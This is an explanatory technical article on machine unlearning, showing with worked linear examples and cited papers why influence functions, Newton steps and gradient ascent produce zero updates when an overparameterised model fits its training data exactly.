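# Why influence functions and other gradient-based unlearning fail when a model fits its training data perfectly

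## What does it mean to unlearn data from a model that fits it perfectly?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular training examples from a trained model. Deleting the examples from a database does not achieve this, because the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them) still reflect those examples. Many unlearning methods use the slope of the training loss, a measure of the model's error, to calculate how the parameters should change. These methods include influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, and gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the unwanted examples. Both can fail when a model fits its training data perfectly, because the slope is then zero.

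### Why anyone removes training data

Privacy law motivated most of the early research on unlearning, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with five exceptions. Erasure is among the data rights that people exercise most often, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators.

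Whether data protection law applies to a trained model depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. If a company processed data unlawfully to build a model, regulators may order it to erase that data or, where this is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. When deciding whether such an order is proportionate, they may consider what the company could do instead, such as retraining the model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that companies face similar demands from copyright holders and licensors.

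Data may also be removed to repair a model. An estimated 20% of the labels in Food-101N, a collection of 310,009 food photographs, are wrong, and a network trained on it learns many of the errors. Attackers can also poison training data by planting examples that teach the model something harmful, and even a small number of these can be worth removing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included malicious documents. About 250 such documents compromised the models to a similar degree at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

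### The retrained model as the standard

Unlearning begins by splitting the training set D into a forget set F, which holds the examples to be removed, and a retain set R, which holds the rest. Training from scratch on R alone gives the retrained model. Because F plays no part in its training, researchers judge an unlearning method by how closely its result matches the retrained model.

Developers do not simply retrain the model because that can take too much time and money. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) needed 422 minutes to retrain an image classifier on a cleaned version of the Food-101N dataset. An unlearning method that gave the bad images random labels and briefly continued training took 41 minutes, and its accuracy was 1.09 percentage points lower (in a single run). For frontier models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $500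 million on the final training runs behind its released models. No company would repeat training on that scale for each deletion request, and it may no longer have all of the original data.

Training also involves chance, since a different random starting point or order of examples gives slightly different parameters. Formal definitions therefore compare the probability distributions of the parameters that unlearning and retraining produce. In (ε, δ)-unlearning, the probability that unlearning produces parameters in any given set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same bound holds with the two procedures swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical, so nobody could tell from the results which procedure was used.

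An unlearned model can meet the standard and still classify the forgotten examples correctly. A model retrained without a particular photograph of a cat may still recognise the cat because it has seen plenty of others, so unlearning that photograph may require almost no change to the model. Triantafillou and colleagues contrast this with a photograph of a cat that someone has labelled "chair". A model can fit that label if the photograph is in its training data, but no model trained without it would call the cat a chair. The mislabelled example is then strongly memorised, meaning that the model is much less likely to predict its label if the example is left out of training. Unlearning it therefore requires a visible change to the model.

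In the same 2026 paper, Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers two problems. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of training on particular examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction but would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set. The failure of influence functions when a model fits its training data perfectly is a problem in untraining, which most of the literature still calls "unlearning".

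When the aim is to repair a model trained on manipulated data, even the retrained model can be a poor target. Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, observe that retraining is a good standard only if someone has identified all the manipulated data, because any left in the retain set still harms the model. Existing methods degrade rapidly once the forget set contains less than 80% of the manipulated examples, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

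Santana and Cordeiro found an odder case, in which the bad examples were images that belonged to none of the model's ten categories and carried arbitrary labels. At a noise rate of 60%, the original model classified 95.11% of test images correctly, while the model retrained without them managed only 90.98%. They attribute this to the discarded images having helped the network learn useful features despite their wrong labels, and to retraining having less data to work with. Cases like these are relevant to whether unlearning should aim to match the retrained model at all, but interpolation causes problems even when everyone agrees on the aim.

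### Loss, gradient and curvature

Write f(θ, x) for the prediction that a model with parameters θ makes for an input x. The loss adds up the model's errors over a set of examples, each an input x with a label y. For squared error it is

L(θ; D) = ½ Σ (y − f(θ, x))², summed over the examples in D.

The difference y − f(θ, x) is the example's residual. (Many papers divide the sum by the number of examples, which does not affect where its minimum lies.)

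The loss gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter:

∇L = (∂L/∂θ₁, ∂L/∂θ₂, …).

The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, takes many small steps in the opposite direction. The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ.

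The Hessian measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. In a direction of high curvature, the loss rises steeply on either side of the minimum. For a linear model with squared loss, if a direction has zero curvature at a minimum, the parameters can move any distance along it without changing the loss.

Interpolation is the state in which the model reproduces every training label:

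f(θ, x) = y for every example in D.

All residuals are then zero, and so is the squared loss, which cannot go lower.

A model is overparameterised if it has enough parameters that many different settings interpolate the data. For a linear model whose training inputs are linearly independent, the condition is

number of parameters > number of examples.

### One best setting, or many

A model with too few parameters to fit its data usually has a single setting that minimizes the loss, so the loss can guide unlearning. Suppose a model with one parameter θ predicts θ for every input, and the training labels are 1 and 3. No value of θ fits both labels, and the loss, ½(1 − θ)² + ½(3 − θ)², has one minimum, at θ = 2. Removing the example with label 3 leaves a retain set whose loss is lowest at θ = 1, which is the value retraining would give. At the old value of 2, the retain-set loss is ½ and its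 gradient is 1, and the positive gradient shows that θ is too high.

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) explains why minimising the loss on the retain set R is not enough to define unlearning when many parameter settings reach the lowest loss. R is part of the training set D, so a model that fits every example in D also fits every example in R. The original model therefore already minimises the retain-set loss before any unlearning, and so does the model retrained on R alone, so this criterion cannot distinguish them.

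A case with two examples is small enough to check by hand. Let the model be linear with three parameters, θ = (a, b, c), so that its prediction is the sum of each parameter times the matching coordinate of the input. The training data are

- x₁ = (1, 0, 0), with label 1
- x₂ = (1, 1, 0), with label 3.

The model fits x₁ only if a = 1 and fits x₂ only if a + b = 3, so fitting both requires b = 2. Both inputs have a zero in the last coordinate, so c can take any value. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 40) both interpolate the data. The original model is the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the interpolating vector with the smallest length √(a² + b² + c²). Here that is (1, 2, 0).

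Suppose we need to unlearn x₂, perhaps because its label was mistyped. The forget set is x₂ and the retain set is x₁. Fitting x₁ requires only that a = 1, and the shortest vector that satisfies this is (1, 0, 0). Unlearning x₂ should therefore change the second coordinate from 2 to 0 and leave the other two unchanged.

| Model | Parameters | Prediction for x₁ | Prediction for x₂ | Loss on retain set | Loss on forget set |
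|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The models make different predictions for x₂. The original predicts 3 only because that label was in the training data, as with the cat labelled as a chair. The models have the same loss on the retain set, and so does (1, 17, −4). An algorithm that starts from the original model and minimises the retain-set loss can stop before its first step, because the original is already a minimiser.

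Stopping there would leave a trace of the deleted example. The second coordinate of x₁ is zero, so training on x₁ alone, starting from zero, could never have produced the 2. Anyone who knew the retain set and the starting point could infer from the 2 that there had been another example, and could learn something about its input. Block and colleagues argue in the same way that the original parameters of any linear model leak information about the forgotten inputs, because those parameters are a combination of all the training inputs.

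Choosing the shortest vector is consistent with ordinary training. Gradient descent that starts from zero and converges ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, as Block and colleagues show, because each step is a combination of the training inputs. When x₁ is the only example, every step is a multiple of (1, 0, 0), so the second and third coordinates stay at zero.

The correct result of unlearning can depend on where training starts. From (0, 5, 0), gradient descent on both examples still ends at (1, 2, 0), but on x₁ alone it ends at (1, 5, 0), because training on x₁ never changes the second coordinate. Two people could therefore have the same original model and the same retain set, yet the correct unlearned model would have a second coordinate of 0 for one of them and 5 for the other. The retain-set loss can't be used to determine which is right, because that depends on how training arrives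 at one of the many settings that fit. Block and colleagues resolve this by choosing the simplest interpolator of the retain set as the target, which is (1, 0, 0) in this example.

The two-point model has only three parameters, but theorists use linear models like it as stand-ins for neural networks. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) does so because overparameterisation leaves many "flat" directions, in which the parameters can move with a negligible effect on predictions, and because earlier work suggested that linear models capture some of the ways in which deep networks generalise. It would be hard to claim a much closer similarity, since the two-point model has the same flat directions wherever its parameters are, whereas those of a deep network generally shift as its parameters move. A calculation that is exact for the two-point model is therefore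 at best a local approximation for a deep network.

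## How do influence functions and a gradient ascent step estimate the effect of deleting data?

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, the parameters a model would have if it were retrained without a given example. As the example's weight in the training loss falls from 1 (fully counted) to 0 (deleted), the parameters that minimise the loss shift. An influence function gives the rate of this shift when the weight is 1, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches 0.

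### From a changing weight to a formula

Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss on a single example z. If z has weight w and every other example has weight 1, the training loss becomes

L_w(θ) = Σ ℓ(θ; z′) + w ℓ(θ; z), where the sum runs over the other examples z′.

Let θ(w) be the parameters that minimise this loss. Then θ(1) is the original model, or θ* for short, and θ(0) is the model retrained without z. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every value of w

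Σ ∇ℓ(θ(w); z′) + w ∇ℓ(θ(w); z) = 0.

If w changes slightly, the left-hand side has to stay at zero. Two things alter it: z's gradient now has a different weight, and the parameters move, which changes the gradients of all the examples at a rate that depends on the Hessian. Differentiating with respect to w gives

∇ℓ(θ(w); z) + H_w θ′(w) = 0,

where H_w is the Hessian of the weighted loss and θ′(w) is the rate at which the parameters move. At w = 1, H_w is simply the Hessian H of the full training loss. If H has an inverse, then

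θ′(1) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*; z).

This is the influence function of z on the parameters. Deleting z changes w by −1, so extrapolating from w = 1 to w = 0 gives

θ(0) ≈ θ* + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*; z).

For a forget set of several examples, the estimate adds up their separate contributions. (Papers that average the loss over n examples treat deletion as a weight change of −1/n. Their Hessian is also n times smaller, so the two factors cancel.)

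The loss gradient in this formula points in the direction that makes the model worse on z. The inverse Hessian makes the step short in directions of high curvature, where moving would badly hurt the fit to the training data, and long in directions of low curvature.

In the one-parameter model with labels 1 and 3, training gives θ* = 2. To estimate the effect of deleting the label 3, the formula uses that example's loss gradient, −(3 − 2) = −1, and the total curvature, H = 2, since each example contributes 1. The estimate is 2 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5. Retraining gives 1, so the estimate covers only half of the distance. It falls short because it follows a straight line from w = 1, where w is the weight on the label 3, while the slope of the exact path, θ(w) = (1 + 3w)/(1 + w), rises from ½ at w = 1 to 2 at w = 0.

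The error almost disappears with more data. Suppose there are 1,000 labels with an average of 2, and one of them, a 3, is deleted. The influence function gives a new average of 2 − 1/1000 and retraining gives 2 − 1/999, a difference of about one millionth.

### From statistics to neural networks

Block and colleagues trace the theory of unlearning to Frank Hampel's 1974 work on influence functions in robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. Louis Jaeckel had proposed a similar idea in 1972, and from 1977 Dennis Cook and others developed ways to measure how much a regression depends on each data point. Their datasets were tiny by today's standards. In 1980, for example, Cook and Sanford Weisberg used a model with 10 parameters and a dataset of 24 examples.

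Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning. They mainly wanted to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples responsible for them. The obstacle was the size of the Hessian, whose number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. Even their classifier of handwritten digits, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, had a Hessian with about 61 million entries. They avoided building this matrix by using a method that needs only its product with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

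To check the estimates, they picked a digit that the classifier got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the classifier without each image in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. The conditions were favourable, because there were about seven training examples per parameter and a ridge penalty guaranteed a single best setting of the parameters.

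Koh and Liang also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, where the theory no longer strictly applies. Training had not converged and the loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added a damping term of 0.01 to make the Hessian safe to invert. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was an encouraging 0.86. However, the network's training loss was still between 0.12 and 0.14, so this result doesn't show that influence functions work when a model fits its training data perfectly. They also "retrained" the network by continuing from the original parameters for 30,000 steps, and the result of that is easier to predict than a network trained from scratch.

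Koh and Liang's analysis of logistic regression gives an early sign of the problem with interpolation. In logistic regression, the size of an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, so examples that the model fits badly have more influence than those it fits well. When they left this factor out of the formula, they overestimated the influence of many training points. The factor therefore makes the estimates more accurate when a model fits some examples better than others, but it shrinks towards zero as the fit improves.

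### Gradient ascent without the curvature

A single step of gradient ascent on the deleted example changes the parameters to

θ* + η ∇ℓ(θ*; z),

where η is a step size that the developer picks. This is the influence function's estimate with the number η in place of H⁻¹. The two agree exactly if the curvature is 1/η in every direction.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, derive gradient ascent from the influence formula slightly differently. They look for a new example that would cancel the deleted example's effect if the model trained on it. An example with the opposite gradient would do this, and one step of gradient descent on it is the same as one step of gradient ascent on the deleted example. The method doesn't require constructing the new example or computing a Hessian.

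Gradient ascent avoids computing the Hessian, but it can damage the model when curvature differs between directions. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the deleted example has gradient (1, 1). The influence function moves the parameters by (0.01, 1), which raises the training loss by about 0.5. Gradient ascent with η = 1 moves them by (1, 1) and raises the loss by about 50, almost entirely because of the change in the first parameter. A step size of 0.01 avoids this large increase, but it moves the second parameter only a hundredth as far as the influence function does. Liu and colleagues warn that ascent without the Hessian can "over-forget" the deleted example, and they add a correction that uses gradients from the remaining data.

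Without the Hessian, the update also lacks information about the retain set. A one-parameter model trained on the labels 1 and 3 ends at their average, θ* = 2, and so does one trained on the labels 0, 3 and 3. Deleting a 3 should move the model to 1 in the first case and to 1.5 in the second. Gradient ascent moves it to 2 − η in both cases, so η should be 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, but someone who has only the model and the deleted label can't tell which to use.

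Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different results after the same deletion. They also derive limits on how closely any method that uses only the model and the forget set can match retraining. These limits don't depend on the model fitting its training data perfectly, so they apply to plain gradient ascent even where the loss gradient is informative.

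Recent methods often use influence functions to guide gradient ascent rather than to compute the whole update. For example, in *IMU*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate the influence of each example to be forgotten and apply stronger ascent to those that score highest. They compute the Hessian only for the network's last layer and only over the forget set, because they assume that the retain set is unavailable. They report that weighting the ascent this way preserves, on average, 30% more of the model's usefulness than uniform ascent does for the same amount of forgetting.

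### Newton steps with a guarantee

The influence function comes with no promise about how much of the deleted data remains detectable. Two papers from around 2020 supplied one, using a close relative called the Newton step. At θ* the loss gradient over the full training set D is zero, so the gradient over the retain set R must be exactly the negative of the gradient over the forget set F. Newton's method replaces the retain-set loss with a quadratic that has the same gradient and Hessian at θ*, then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic:

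θ* − H_R⁻¹ ∇L(θ*; R) = θ* + H_R⁻¹ ∇L(θ*; F).

Here H_R is the Hessian of the retain set, whereas the influence function uses the Hessian of the full data. In the example with labels 1 and 3, H_R = 1 and the Newton step gives 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which is the retrained model. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), Daryl Pregibon noticed in 1981 that this step predicts the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression remarkably well.

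The literature does not apply this distinction consistently. Guo and colleagues, whose method comes next, call their update an influence function. Block and colleagues describe the Hessian in this line of work as computed on the full data, but the formulas in both of the original unlearning papers use the retain set.

**Certified removal.** Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, consider linear models, including logistic regression, with a convex loss and a ridge penalty of (λn/2)‖θ‖². Since the penalty grows with the number of examples n, deleting m examples also removes m shares of it. Their update is

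θ⁻ = θ* + H_R⁻¹ [∇L(θ*; F) + mλθ*],

where H_R includes the penalty on the remaining examples. The penalty gives the loss some curvature in every direction, so there is exactly one minimiser and H_R always has an inverse.

For least-squares regression the loss is already quadratic, and the update lands exactly on the retrained model. For other losses it lands nearby, leaving a small nonzero gradient on the retain set. Guo and colleagues prove that, for one deletion, the length of this leftover gradient is at most

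4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where C is an upper limit on the size of an example's loss gradient and γ limits how quickly the second derivative of the loss can change. (The inputs must have length at most 1.) The bound improves with more data and gets worse as λ shrinks. With no ridge penalty there is no bound at all.

An unlearned model can be close to the retrained model and still reveal the deleted example. In the two-point model, the second coordinate can reveal it even if unlearning shrinks that coordinate to 0.001. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term, b·θ, to the loss when they first train the model. The term shifts the minimum by an unpredictable amount, so an observer who finds a small leftover gradient can't tell whether it comes from b or from an imperfect deletion. The noise can hide only a limited amount of leftover gradient, so the developer has to retrain once the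 total bound across deletions exceeds that limit.

Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes, training linear classifiers on features from a network trained on other, public images. Adding enough noise to allow more than 10,000 deletions reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. The guarantee covers only the linear classifier because the method does not support non-convex losses, such as those of a whole deep network.

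**Unlearning without the training data.** Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, designed a version for a developer who no longer has the retain set. During training, the developer stores the Hessian of the full data. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm subtracts the forgotten examples' share and takes a Newton step:

H_R = H − Σ ∇²ℓ(θ*; z), summed over F

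θ̄ = θ* + H_R⁻¹ ∇L(θ*; F).

Sekhari and colleagues write this with averages, which gives the same result. The stored matrix has d² entries for a model with d parameters, however many examples it was trained on. The algorithm again uses the inverse of the retain-set Hessian, but without accessing the retained examples.

The proof requires each example's loss to be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some λ > 0 in every direction. It also requires a limit G on the size of each gradient and a limit M on how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move. For losses that are convex but not strongly so, Sekhari and colleagues add a ridge penalty, which makes their update the same as that of Guo and colleagues. The distance between θ̄ and the retrained parameters is then at most

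2MG²m² / (λ³n²).

Doubling the number of deletions quadruples this bound, and doubling the size of the training set cuts it to a quarter.

Sekhari and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the parameters after the update to mask the remaining error, in proportion to the bound on that error. Training needs no noise. Their guarantee is a form of (ε, δ)-unlearning that compares the result with the same algorithm's output for a retrained model and an empty forget set, so both outputs contain noise.

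Because the noise is small, the method can delete on the order of n/d^¼ examples before accuracy on new data falls by more than a fixed amount. Differential privacy, the alternative, adds enough noise to hide any group of examples, whichever ones are later deleted, and its limit is on the order of n/√d. Ignoring constants, with d = 10,000 parameters, that is a tenth of the data compared with a hundredth. The speed advantage is less certain. In the published version of the paper, Sekhari and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can take less computation for large forget sets, if the data are still available.

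### Many examples and few parameters

These estimates work well in the classical case because deleting one example among many barely changes the model. A model with few parameters can't fit every label exactly, so a typical example has a nonzero residual and therefore a nonzero loss gradient. After deletion, the gradient on the retain set is the negative of that example's gradient. A step against the retain-set gradient, corrected for curvature by the inverse Hessian, moves the model towards the retrained one.

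The Hessian is a sum over n examples, so it grows with the dataset while the gradient of a single example doesn't. The step is therefore of order 1/n. Removing one example also changes the Hessian by a fraction of about 1/n, if many other examples contribute curvature in the same directions. The error in the step is then of order 1/n², as it was with the 1,000 labels. Rubinstein and Hopkins give the same explanation for why the influence function and the Newton step nearly agree in this setting.

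The reasoning weakens well before a model has enough parameters to interpolate. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) observe in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that earlier guarantees implicitly assume far fewer parameters than examples. They analyse regularised models in which both numbers grow at a fixed ratio. There, a single Newton step is unreliable even for deleting one example, but two steps suffice. The second step recomputes the gradient and the Hessian at the new parameters, which corrects for some of the change in curvature over the first step.

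*High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review from May 2026, finds that most theoretical work on unlearning still concerns the classical case of models with few parameters and convex losses.

### Assumptions that interpolation breaks

The assumptions that may fail are those about the minimum and the data around it. The smoothness of the loss is not the problem, since a squared loss is just as smooth when every residual is zero.

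| Assumption | Why the estimate needs it | What happens in an overparameterised model that interpolates |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has one minimiser | θ(w) must be a single, definite set of parameters | Many settings fit equally well |
| The Hessian has an inverse | The derivation solves for θ′(1) by inverting H | Some directions have zero curvature |
| The forgotten example has a nonzero loss gradient | The gradient supplies the direction and size of the step | The gradient is zero |
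| Deletion barely changes the Hessian | The influence function extrapolates along a straight line | One example may supply all the curvature in some direction |

A unique minimiser matters more than convexity. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for a broad family of methods that includes the Newton variants, and its proof extends to some non-convex problems. The proof still requires a single global minimum, because unlearning and retraining must end close to the same point for a modest amount of noise to hide the difference between them.

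A ridge penalty restores the unique minimiser and the invertible Hessian, but a penalised model can fit its training data perfectly only if its parameters are all zero. At the minimum θ*, the examples' loss gradients and the penalty's gradient, λnθ*, must sum to zero. If the model fits every example perfectly, the loss gradients are all zero, so θ* must be zero too. The guarantee of Guo and colleagues therefore covers models that nearly fit their data, but not a model with nonzero parameters that fits it perfectly.

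Sekhari and colleagues assume that the loss on every example is strongly convex, which also rules out the cases where a model fits its data perfectly and deleting an example changes the model. Under this assumption, each example's loss has a single best setting of the parameters. A model can fit all the examples perfectly only if they share that setting, and it remains the best setting after one of them is deleted.

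Damping makes the Hessian invertible without changing the trained model, so a developer can still compute an influence function for a model that fits its training data perfectly. But the formula then multiplies the inverse of the damped Hessian by a loss gradient of zero, so the result is zero. Block and colleagues prove that updates of this kind do not change the parameters, apart from any added noise.

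## Why do these updates become zero at interpolation?

Influence functions, Newton steps and gradient ascent all follow the same recipe: take loss gradients at the original parameters, multiply them by a matrix, and add the result to those parameters. Block and colleagues call this loss-gradient unlearning. Their definition covers any method whose result has the form

θ* − P_R ∇L(θ*; R) + P_F ∇L(θ*; F) + ξ,

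where ξ is random noise that averages zero, and P_R and P_F are positive semi-definite matrices. (Such a matrix can stretch, shrink or turn a vector, but never turns it by more than a right angle.) The choice of matrices determines the method.

| Method | P_R, applied to the retain-set gradient | P_F, applied to the forget-set gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0 | Inverse Hessian of the full data, usually damped |
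| Newton step | Inverse Hessian of the retain set | 0 |
| One step of gradient ascent | 0 | η times the identity |
| One step of further training on the retain set | η times the identity | 0 |
| One step of descent on R and ascent on F together | η times the identity | A second step size times the identity |

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the model interpolates the training set D, and the loss on an example is lowest when the prediction equals the label. Block and colleagues prove that every loss-gradient method then returns θ* + ξ, whatever the forget set is.

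1. Take any example (x, y) in D. The model predicts y exactly, so the loss on this example is as low as it can be. No other parameters could give a lower value, so θ* minimises the loss on this example alone.
2. The gradient of a differentiable function is zero at a minimum, so ∇ℓ(θ*; x, y) = 0.
3. The gradients over R and F are sums of such terms, so both are zero.
4. Any matrix multiplied by a zero vector gives a zero vector, which leaves θ* + ξ.

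The proof does not depend on how the model computes its predictions. It does not assume convexity or linearity, so it holds for deep networks as well as linear models, provided the fit is exact.

In the two-point example, the original parameters are (1, 2, 0) and the gradient of the squared loss on an example is −(y − θ·x)x. This gives

- for x₁: −(1 − 1) × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0)
- for x₂: −(3 − 3) × (1, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0).

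Without noise, every method in the table therefore returns (1, 2, 0), whereas retraining without x₂ gives (1, 0, 0). If the request were to delete x₁ instead, retraining would give (1.5, 1.5, 0), the shortest vector that fits x₂, but the methods would still return (1, 2, 0). Their output can't depend on which example someone wants to delete, because all the gradients are the same.

The noise does not help much. Its mean is zero, so the expected parameters are still the original ones. Noise much larger than 2 could hide whether the second coordinate started at 2 or at 0, and this might satisfy a formal definition of unlearning. But noise of that size in the first coordinate would swamp the prediction for x₁, which should be 1. Adding noise worked for Sekhari and colleagues because their Newton step had already brought the model close to the retrained one.

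The zero update that the theorem establishes is sometimes correct. If three points lie on a straight line, a line fitted to them has no residuals, and deleting one point leaves the same line because the other two still determine it. In the two-point example, only x₂ determines the second coordinate, so deleting it changes the result of training and the zero update is wrong. The same is generally true of an overparameterised model, since each example adds a constraint that the others do not.

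### Zero for each example, not only in total

A total gradient of zero does not prevent unlearning. In the one-parameter model with labels 1 and 3, the two examples' gradients cancel at the minimum, so deleting either example leaves a nonzero gradient that a Newton step can use.

Interpolation is a stronger condition, which the optimisation paper *Localize, Restart, Accelerate* (2026) defines as one point that minimises every individual loss. For convex, differentiable losses, this is equivalent to every individual gradient being zero at that point. Without convexity the equivalence fails, because a gradient can also be zero where the fit is poor. The theorem relies only on the direction that always holds, which is that an exact fit implies a zero gradient.

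This property helps training. Stochastic gradient descent updates a model using one example, or a small batch, at a time. At an ordinary minimum, the individual gradients still differ from zero, so updates with a fixed step size keep moving the parameters. At interpolation, as *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (2018) notes, the gradient for each point goes to zero, so the updates do too. Nonzero gradients at the minimum slow training, but influence functions use them to estimate the effect of deleting an example.

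Methods that use the influence estimate indirectly have the same problem. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi et al., 2026) studies one such method, Deep Perturbation Learning. It multiplies the forget-set gradient by an inverse Hessian to get an influence vector, uses that vector to find small changes to the training images, and then briefly trains the model on the altered images. If the model fits the forget set exactly, the influence vector is zero, so the calculated changes to the images are zero too.

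### The factor that disappears

By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared loss on one example is

∇ℓ(θ; x, y) = −(y − f(θ, x)) ∇f(θ, x),

or minus the residual times the output gradient. At interpolation the residual is zero, but the output gradient generally isn't. For x₂ in the two-point example, the output gradient is (1, 1, 0): raising either of the first two parameters raises the prediction for x₂, while the third parameter has no effect on it. This is true whether the label is 3 or 300.

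The Hessian also retains this information. For squared loss it equals

H = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ − Σ (y − f) ∇²f, summed over the training examples,

and at interpolation the second sum vanishes, which leaves a matrix built entirely from output gradients. An influence function therefore multiplies a matrix that still depends on the forgotten example by a vector that no longer does.

Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, turn this observation into an exact identity. They compare two questions about a trained model. An influence function concerns an example's weight: how would a prediction change if the example counted slightly more in training? Their "target-response Jacobian" concerns its label: how would the prediction change if the label were slightly higher? An example of the second question is what a house-price model would predict if the most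 expensive homes in its training data had sold for more. The answers differ only by the residual:

influence of an example = sensitivity to its label × its residual.

The proof differentiates the condition that the total gradient is zero at the trained parameters, once with respect to the label y and once with respect to the weight w. Write r for the example's residual and ∇f for its output gradient. For squared loss, the two derivatives are

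H (∂θ/∂y) − ∇f = 0, so ∂θ/∂y = H⁻¹ ∇f

H (∂θ/∂w) − r ∇f = 0, so ∂θ/∂w = r H⁻¹ ∇f.

The second result is r times the first. Multiplying both by the output gradient of any prediction converts changes in parameters into changes in that prediction, which gives the identity. The identity also holds for logistic and Poisson regression if the residual is the difference between the label and the predicted probability or rate. A version for classifiers with several classes has one residual per class.

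Geertsema and Geertsema use this to interpret deletion as a change of label. Deleting an example lowers its weight by 1, which to first order has the same effect as lowering its label by r. Since r is the label minus the prediction, this changes the label to the model's prediction. In the one-parameter model with labels 1 and 3, the prediction is 2, so deleting the 3 is like changing it to a 2. The average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, which is the influence function's estimate.

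The estimate is wrong because the influence function changes the deleted point's label to the original model's prediction, when reproducing the retrained model exactly requires the retrained model's prediction. In the averaging example, the label 3 would have to become 1, and the average of 1 and 1 is 1, which matches the retrained model. In the two-point example, the label of x₂ would also have to change from 3 to 1, and the shortest vector that fits the new labels is (1, 0, 0), the retrained model. But at interpolation the original model already predicts 3 for x₂, so the influence function leaves the label unchanged.

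### Interpolation collapse

The identity requires an invertible Hessian, which an overparameterised model lacks when it interpolates without a penalty. Geertsema and Geertsema therefore consider a sequence of models that fit their training data more and more closely. If the largest residual shrinks to zero while the sensitivities to labels stay bounded, every influence must also shrink to zero, because its size is the size of a residual times that of a bounded number. They call this "interpolation collapse".

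Replacing the Hessian with an approximation does not prevent the influences from going to zero. The identity still holds if the influences and sensitivities use the same invertible substitute, such as a damped Hessian, because the residual enters through the loss gradient, not the curvature. The influences then go to zero as long as these sensitivities stay bounded.

Kernel ridge regression allows a direct check. It predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. A ridge penalty λ controls how closely the model fits the training data, and the model approaches interpolation as λ approaches zero. Geertsema and Geertsema trained the model on 2,000 points from Friedman #1, a standard synthetic regression problem. They then made 100 random changes to the labels, one label at a time, refitting the model after each change and recording how far its predictions moved at 2,000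 other points.

They scored each estimate by R², which is 1 if the estimate predicts every shift perfectly, 0 if it does as well as always predicting the average shift, and negative if it does worse. The figures are medians over the 2,000 predictions.

| Ridge penalty λ | R² of sensitivity to labels | R² of influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | −0.062 |
| 0.000001 | 1.000 | −0.002 |

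The perfect scores follow from the algebra, because the predictions of kernel ridge regression are a linear function of the labels. At λ = 0.001, the influence predictions were slightly worse than predicting no change. At λ = 0.000001, the influence score is almost exactly zero because the method now predicts almost no change, rather than because its estimate has improved.

The same paper reports larger gaps for small neural networks with one hidden layer. On Friedman #1, two physics datasets (one with a million examples) and the MNIST handwritten digits, sensitivity to labels scored between 0.92 and 1.00, while influence scored between −0.42 and −0.20. These results are weaker evidence about interpolation than they appear, because the networks were trained with a ridge penalty and did not fit their data exactly. On Friedman #1 and the physics datasets, influence failed mainly because multiplying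 by a mix of positive and negative residuals scrambled the direction of the predicted changes, which then had almost no correlation with the real ones.

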